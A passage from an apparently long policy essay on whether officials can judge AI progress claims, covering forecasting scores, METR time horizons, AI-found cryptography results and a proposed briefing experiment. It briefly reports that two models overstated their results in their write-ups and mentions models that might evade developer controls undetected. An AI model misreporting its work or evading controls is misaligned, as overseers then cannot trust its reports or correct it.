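| Does the test cover everything in the claim? (content validity) | No, contestants solve six set problems and never have to decide which problems are worth solving |
| Do the scores agree with an accepted standard? (criterion validity) | Only in part, because human medalists take the same test but not all of them become research mathematicians |
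| Does the test measure the ability itself? (construct validity) | Unclear, because a system could have learned contest techniques |
| Does the result hold in other settings? (external validity) | Unknown, because research can take years and a conjecture may turn out to be false |
| What happens when people act on the score? (consequential validity) | Officials could rely on the system for work nobody has tested it on |

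The brief adds that expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A legislator in September 2025 would therefore have been right to reject the broad claim as unproven, but not to treat it as false. A year later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which is much better evidence of research ability than any contest. The brief's questions help an official decide how much a given result supports a claim, but they don't help predict what AI will be able to do next year.

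Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same method to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. The best models now score around 95%, according to the UN panel. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending that claim to other sciences would require questions from medicine or engineering, and some that aren't multiple choice. A high score does little to support the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, because GPQA doesn't test reasoning outside science.

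### Whether high standards favor delay

If a government waits for proof before it regulates, those who benefit from inaction get their way for as long as the evidence is incomplete. The *Science* article acknowledges that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation and that fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change. The UN panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", since good evidence may come too late to act on. The problem is worst for loss of control, because the clearest possible proof would be the disaster itself.

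The twenty authors reply that thin evidence is a reason to collect more. They say governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers from being banned or sued for testing a model's defenses. Governments can also agree in advance on what they will do if certain evidence appears. Marcus and Kokotajlo expect AI to automate AI research at very different times, but they could still agree on what a government should do when it happens.

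This works well for dangers that give some warning, but less well when the warning is hard to see. A plan that begins "if a model can evade its developer's controls" depends on somebody noticing that the model can do so, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect this.

Another reply comes from a meeting at the US Capitol in September 2025, where about 80 officials, researchers and others discussed AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants varied widely in their estimates of when AGI would arrive, but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. They favored "no-regrets" measures that would be useful whichever forecast proved right, such as giving the government its own capacity to test models. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence for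 now, funded and co-hosted the event, so the agreement may partly reflect who was invited, although the argument for no-regrets measures doesn't depend on who attended.

A high standard of proof also delays regulation if regulators must show that a model is dangerous, or delays the model's use if a company must show that it is safe enough for a hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers in critical fields such as health care to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses the system. An official who asks for "more evidence" therefore hasn't taken a position until they say who has to provide it.

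### A claim that specialists could check

A dispute over AI and cryptography in the autumn of 2026 showed how fast experts can settle a claim when they have the evidence. On November 30, Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography that it had found using unreleased Claude models. Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and it is a leading candidate to replace codes that future quantum computers could break. NIST has based several of its new standards on it, so a result that undermined it would have been alarming.

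Anthropic had sent the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their verdict came out on the same day as the papers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices. These lattices consist of k components, each of size n. The number of steps in the attack grows roughly as

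n^(p(k) × log n),

where p(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this is much slower growth than researchers had expected. Take n^(log₂ n) as a simplified case. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

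But the NIST standards keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components, which increases k. The new attack would also need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the weakest versions. Older attacks need far less computation, and even those are far from practical.

The group concluded that the standards are not broken and that organizations should keep moving to them. It expected the attack to improve but could not say whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. It therefore recommended measures that are worthwhile either way: choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining codes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a broken code is easy to replace.

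Three days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Reporters could also cite the reviewers instead of setting one expert against another. On the day of publication, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) already reported that reviewers considered current data safe.

The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that Anthropic published the proofs for the attack in a form that a computer can check step by step. People could therefore confirm that the mathematics was correct without trusting the company's account, but they still had to work out what it meant for the standards. They also had to take Anthropic's word that it had found no better attack that works on ordinary computers, because a proof can't show how thoroughly the company searched.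 For that reason, the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

### The findings nobody could check

That same week, a second set of findings caused much more confusion. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said they posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's new standards.

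Specialists had to resort to studying the wording of official advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) looked at which codes the National Security Agency (NSA) was telling people to abandon and inferred that a widely used family based on elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than believed. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that NIST's stated confidence seems to cover only the published lattice results. He worries that frightened organizations will take important systems offline in a rush to replace their codes.

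There is a good case for secrecy here, because publishing a weakness helps attackers before anyone can repair it. But secrecy meant that some of the world's best-qualified people had to judge the government's claim much as a layperson would. This may become more common. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported that the NSA shut down the laboratories' cryptography research and proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at future findings.

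A forecast of AGI by 2032 is harder to settle than either set of findings. The lattice result was a precise statement with a proof, whereas AGI has no agreed definition and no proof could show when it will arrive. Opening every laboratory's files would let outsiders see how fast internal models are improving, but they would still disagree about how long the trend will last. The cryptographers had the same problem when they tried to predict how far the new attack would improve.

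Officials can, however, ask forecasters for smaller claims that they can check sooner. The Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for abilities that matter to policy, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision. An expert who expects AGI by 2032 could predict what share of a laboratory's experiments AI will run unaided by the end of 2027, and a skeptic could give a lower figure. A government institute with access to the laboratory could then check who was closer, and forecasting panels could score both predictions.

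## Were policymakers better or worse calibrated?

Forecasting researchers usually score predictions with the Brier score. A forecaster gives each event a probability between 0 and 1, and a judge later records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is an average over all the events:

Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

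Suppose an official gives each of ten AI milestones a 20% chance, and six of them happen. The official scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on each of those six and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on each of the other four, for an average of 0.40. A colleague who gave each milestone a 60% chance scores 0.16 on each of the six and 0.36 on each of the other four, for an average of 0.24.

The colleague is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the events called 60% likely happened, but the resulting score of 0.24 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every milestone 50%. If someone gives all ten milestones the same probability p, the score is 0.24 + (p − 0.6)², where the second term is the penalty for bad calibration. The 0.24 shrinks only if the forecaster can tell which milestones will happen. An official who gave 90% to the right six and 10% to the other four would score 0.01. News coverage could therefore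 improve officials' calibration by moving their forecasts closer to the overall share of milestones that happen, without helping them judge which claims about AI to believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute also uses the Brier Index, an easier-to-read version of the Brier score. The index runs from 0 to 100%, with 50% for coin-flip guessing and 100% for perfect foresight, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a post by Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company. The conversion does not change anyone's rank.

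Forecasts of a single catastrophe can't be judged this way. If the true chance of extinction were 1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten years. If it did survive, someone who had said 0% every year would score better than someone who had correctly said 1%. People could score forecasts of a smaller disaster after it happened, but one event can't show whether a 5% forecast was too high or too low.

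### What forecasters got wrong in 2022

Forecasts about AI can take years to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters about the International Mathematical Olympiad, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers. AI did better than either group expected on all four questions about AI tests.

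| Result that AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, these figures give a Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both groups would have scored far better, at 0.25, by assigning a 50% probability to every question. But all four results happened, so anyone who gave high probabilities would do well on this small set, and the four misses reflect a single mistake about how fast language models would improve.

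Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so they had not simply underrated technology in general. For instance, the specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. An official with no technical training could therefore have matched most of the experts by extending the trend. The choice of questions favored these rules somewhat, because many were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend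 rule either.

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term danger were all close to zero. Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence a novice can get, but these results suggest that they don't help a novice choose between people who fear extinction and people who don't.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

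The newsletter AI Digest surveyed a very different group, 421 people who had forecast how 2025 would turn out. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyze the results. Half of the respondents expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| Question | Latest figure when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
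|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | under 0.5% | 2% | about 0.6% |

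These forecasters predicted test scores well but did worse on outcomes outside the tests, guessing half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each.

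Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. Someone can predict next year's scores correctly and still think human-level machines are a long way off if they doubt that the scores measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades. So an official could not tell whose timeline to believe from a year of accurate predictions about test scores.

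### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts from the kind of people officials would consult. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

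Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, which lets the researchers separate two sources of uncertainty. About 49% of the variation in the forecasts came from individual experts being unsure, and 51% came from experts disagreeing. An official who hears only one expert therefore misses about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert is candid about the margin of error.

The panel's computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave broadly similar forecasts. This weakens the worry that Republican and Democratic legislators, who prefer different sources, would hear conflicting accounts of AI's progress. The panel differed more from the heads of the AI laboratories, who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel rejected such early dates. An official who consults "the industry" may therefore hear a different forecast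 from a chief executive than from an engineer.

One question asked experts to predict whether the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, so their answers don't give the chance that progress will actually be slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

The panel's survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked about AGI in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050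 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Those dates are too distant to score soon, so the survey also asked about something METR measures regularly. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, then fits a curve for each AI model that predicts its chance of success from the human working time. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 80%. Its 50% horizon is longer, because it is the length at which that chance falls to 50%.

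| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before it closed, METR credited an early version of Claude Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast for the year and came within 24 minutes of the superforecasters' forecast, with more than seven months left.

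Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings beyond that result. AI would reach eight hours around late October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or around late February 2027 if it doubles every seven. Both dates are well before 2028. They are extrapolations, but the 2022 tournament gave little reason to prefer an individual forecaster's judgment to an extrapolated trend.

### Whether the measurements mean what they seem to

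A forecaster can predict METR's number correctly while an official misunderstands it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do a day's work in every job. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, come with full instructions, and have answers that a computer can check. The people timed for the human comparison had little prior knowledge of each project, like a new hire or freelancer, so an experienced employee would often finish the same work sooner.

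Horizons also vary greatly by type of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Two reanalyses tested the time-horizon measure itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human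 times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. Officials can therefore trust the estimated doubling time more than any particular horizon estimate.

### High scores and unfinished work

AI progress in mathematics has far exceeded the skeptics' expectations. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026. The best score was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. These forecasts aren't strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's score, but a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems has very probably passed 75% on the easier tiers. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam have also risen steeply since early 2025.

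The median LEAP expert had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026. The forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how early the result came. A 60% chance over fifteen years, with the same chance each year, implies only about 6% in any one year. In December 2026, an internal Anthropic model settled another famous question, the invariant subspace problem, by finding a counterexample, as the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported.

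Tests on less tidy work support more caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. A month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

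METR found a similar contrast when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which are easy to recognize in mathematics and hard to recognize when choosing a direction for research.

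Effects on the economy have been slower still. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the low end of its range over two years. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption predicts this, though productivity figures reflect many things besides AI. The revenue figures are evidence against slow adoption, since customers were paying AI companies nearly five times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier.

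People who expected fast progress have been closer to the truth on tests with clear answers, though even they often guessed too low. Cautious predictions have been more accurate so far about open-ended work and wider economic effects.

### Scoring named predictions

Few well-known people in the dispute have made predictions that include a date, a threshold and a probability. A date and a threshold are enough to check whether a prediction came true.

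| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by about August 2025 | Too fast: about 75% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | An 80% time horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025 | Too fast: 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
| β-redex, a skeptical forum commenter, August 2025 | No model with eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025 | Correct |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Probably too slow: about 12 hours by February |
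| Elon Musk | AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025 | No agreed test |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Not yet due |

The first three rows come from a forum thread, tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), where readers compared GPT-5 with the path in *AI 2027*. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and β-redex could not see how any model would reach eight times that within the year. The prediction held, but Claude Mythos came close to that level by May 2026.

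Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were good arguments for an even faster path, with a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that the faster path had not happened. The forecast is hard to score because Greenblatt had called that path plausible, not likely.

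Cotra, who works at METR, made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra extended the trend, added a little in case it was speeding up, and forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. By March, Cotra (2026) had withdrawn this forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The February measurement behind the change had a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also doubted whether a "time horizon" means much for projects lasting weeks, which people normally divide among a team.

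The skeptics' best-known claims are harder to put in such a table. Marcus's 2022 statement that deep learning was hitting a wall included no date or test, so its defenders and critics can both point to evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation to take decades, so their prediction can't be scored for a long time. Erdil's forecast, reported by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is unusual in including both a date and a probability, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

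The *AI 2027* scenario can look too slow or too fast, depending on the evidence used to assess it. In early November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the world was several months ahead of the scenario, because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Twelve days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario implied tasks more than 100 times as long as those the companies saw their models complete.

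Mowshowitz looked at the pace of improvement at one company, which METR thought could be about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, whereas Naam looked at the length of everyday research tasks. Outsiders can't easily check either measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. An official who read only Mowshowitz or only Naam would wrongly conclude that events had settled the matter.

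### What coverage did to officials

None of the surveys or experiments on officials described above recorded what officials read about AI and then scored their forecasts, so they can't show directly whether coverage of the dispute made policymakers better or worse calibrated. The forecasting studies can't show this either, because they compare experts, superforecasters and the public, with no separate group of officials. IST's national security specialists did give dates for AGI-like systems, but it is too early to score those forecasts, and IST's definition of AGI differs from LEAP's.

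Some indirect evidence suggests that coverage helped. The public expected slower progress than the LEAP experts on most questions, and AI then exceeded even the experts' forecasts on several tests. If officials started with views like the public's, any report of a striking result would have moved their forecasts of test scores in the right direction, whether or not they understood it. In their climate experiments, Nyhan, Porter and Wood also found that accurate science news makes beliefs more accurate, at least for a while.

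Other evidence suggests harm to calibration. Koehler found that reading two opposing comments makes people think experts are more divided on points where they largely agree, and the LEAP experts agree on some things. The median expert gave a 75% chance that AI would assist with at least 9% of American working hours by 2030, more than double the 4.1% in late 2024. A debate between Hinton and LeCun could easily make an official think experts are divided even on this forecast. Coverage of a single disappointing product can mislead too, as Krishnan's reaction to GPT-5 showed.

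Enthusiastic coverage can mislead officials in a different way. MIT Technology Review, as cited by Newsroom America, said that people often misread METR's chart because its measures are complicated. An official who thought an eight-hour horizon meant that AI could replace an office worker for a day would forecast the next test score well but employment poorly.

Coverage may also have had very little effect. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked the same people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20, and the public's by only 0.07. Nine months of constant news about AI hardly changed the views of people who did not follow the subject for a living. Many officials are probably more like the public in this respect.

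It is hard to choose between these accounts, mainly because nearly every official has seen some of the dispute, which leaves no comparison group. Coverage also grew at the same time as AI itself improved. The surveys of local officials before and after ChatGPT's release, for example, can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of trying ChatGPT.

A before-and-after comparison could be misleading. Suppose officials gave a milestone a 20% chance before two-sided coverage and 45% after it, and the milestone happened. Their Brier score would improve from 0.64 to about 0.30. But if similar officials who used AI tools and never saw the coverage went from 20% to 60%, they would have scored 0.16. The coverage would then have made officials less accurate than they would have been without it, even though their forecasts improved.

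The comparison also depends on what would replace the coverage. Two-sided reporting might inform policymakers less well than a story showing the spread of a panel's forecasts, but better than a company's press release or no news at all. A critic who says the media misled policymakers needs to say which alternative would have informed them better.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could supply the missing comparison group by randomly assigning officials and their staff to receive different weekly briefings for six months:

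- two experts who disagree, with equal space for each
- the same two experts, with each one's record and the spread of a large panel's forecasts
- new test results and data on AI use, with no experts quoted
- a subject unrelated to AI

Every participant would forecast the same twenty events before and after the briefings, and each event would have a clear outcome within a year of the second forecast. The events should cover test scores, company revenue, adoption by businesses and security incidents, since the 2025 forecasters did well on test scores and badly on some of the others. The officials would answer anonymously, because a published forecast soon becomes a political position. Participants would keep reading their usual news, so the study would measure the effect of adding a type of coverage, not the effect of having no coverage.

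The experiment would need about 1,000 participants across its four groups if officials' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 and a briefing changes the mean by 0.02. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs 16 × (0.08/0.02)², or 256, people. Only 129 state legislative offices answered Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's survey, so the researchers would probably also have to recruit local officials and legislative staff.

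Random assignment makes the groups of officials similar, but they all forecast the same year, so even with a larger sample the results would depend partly on how fast AI happened to advance that year. If it advanced unusually fast, the officials whose briefing raised forecasts the most would score best, even if the briefing's reasoning was poor. In a slow year, they would score worst. The researchers would have to repeat the study over several years and check whether the better-informed officials could tell which events would happen, as well as whether their forecasts were high or low overall.
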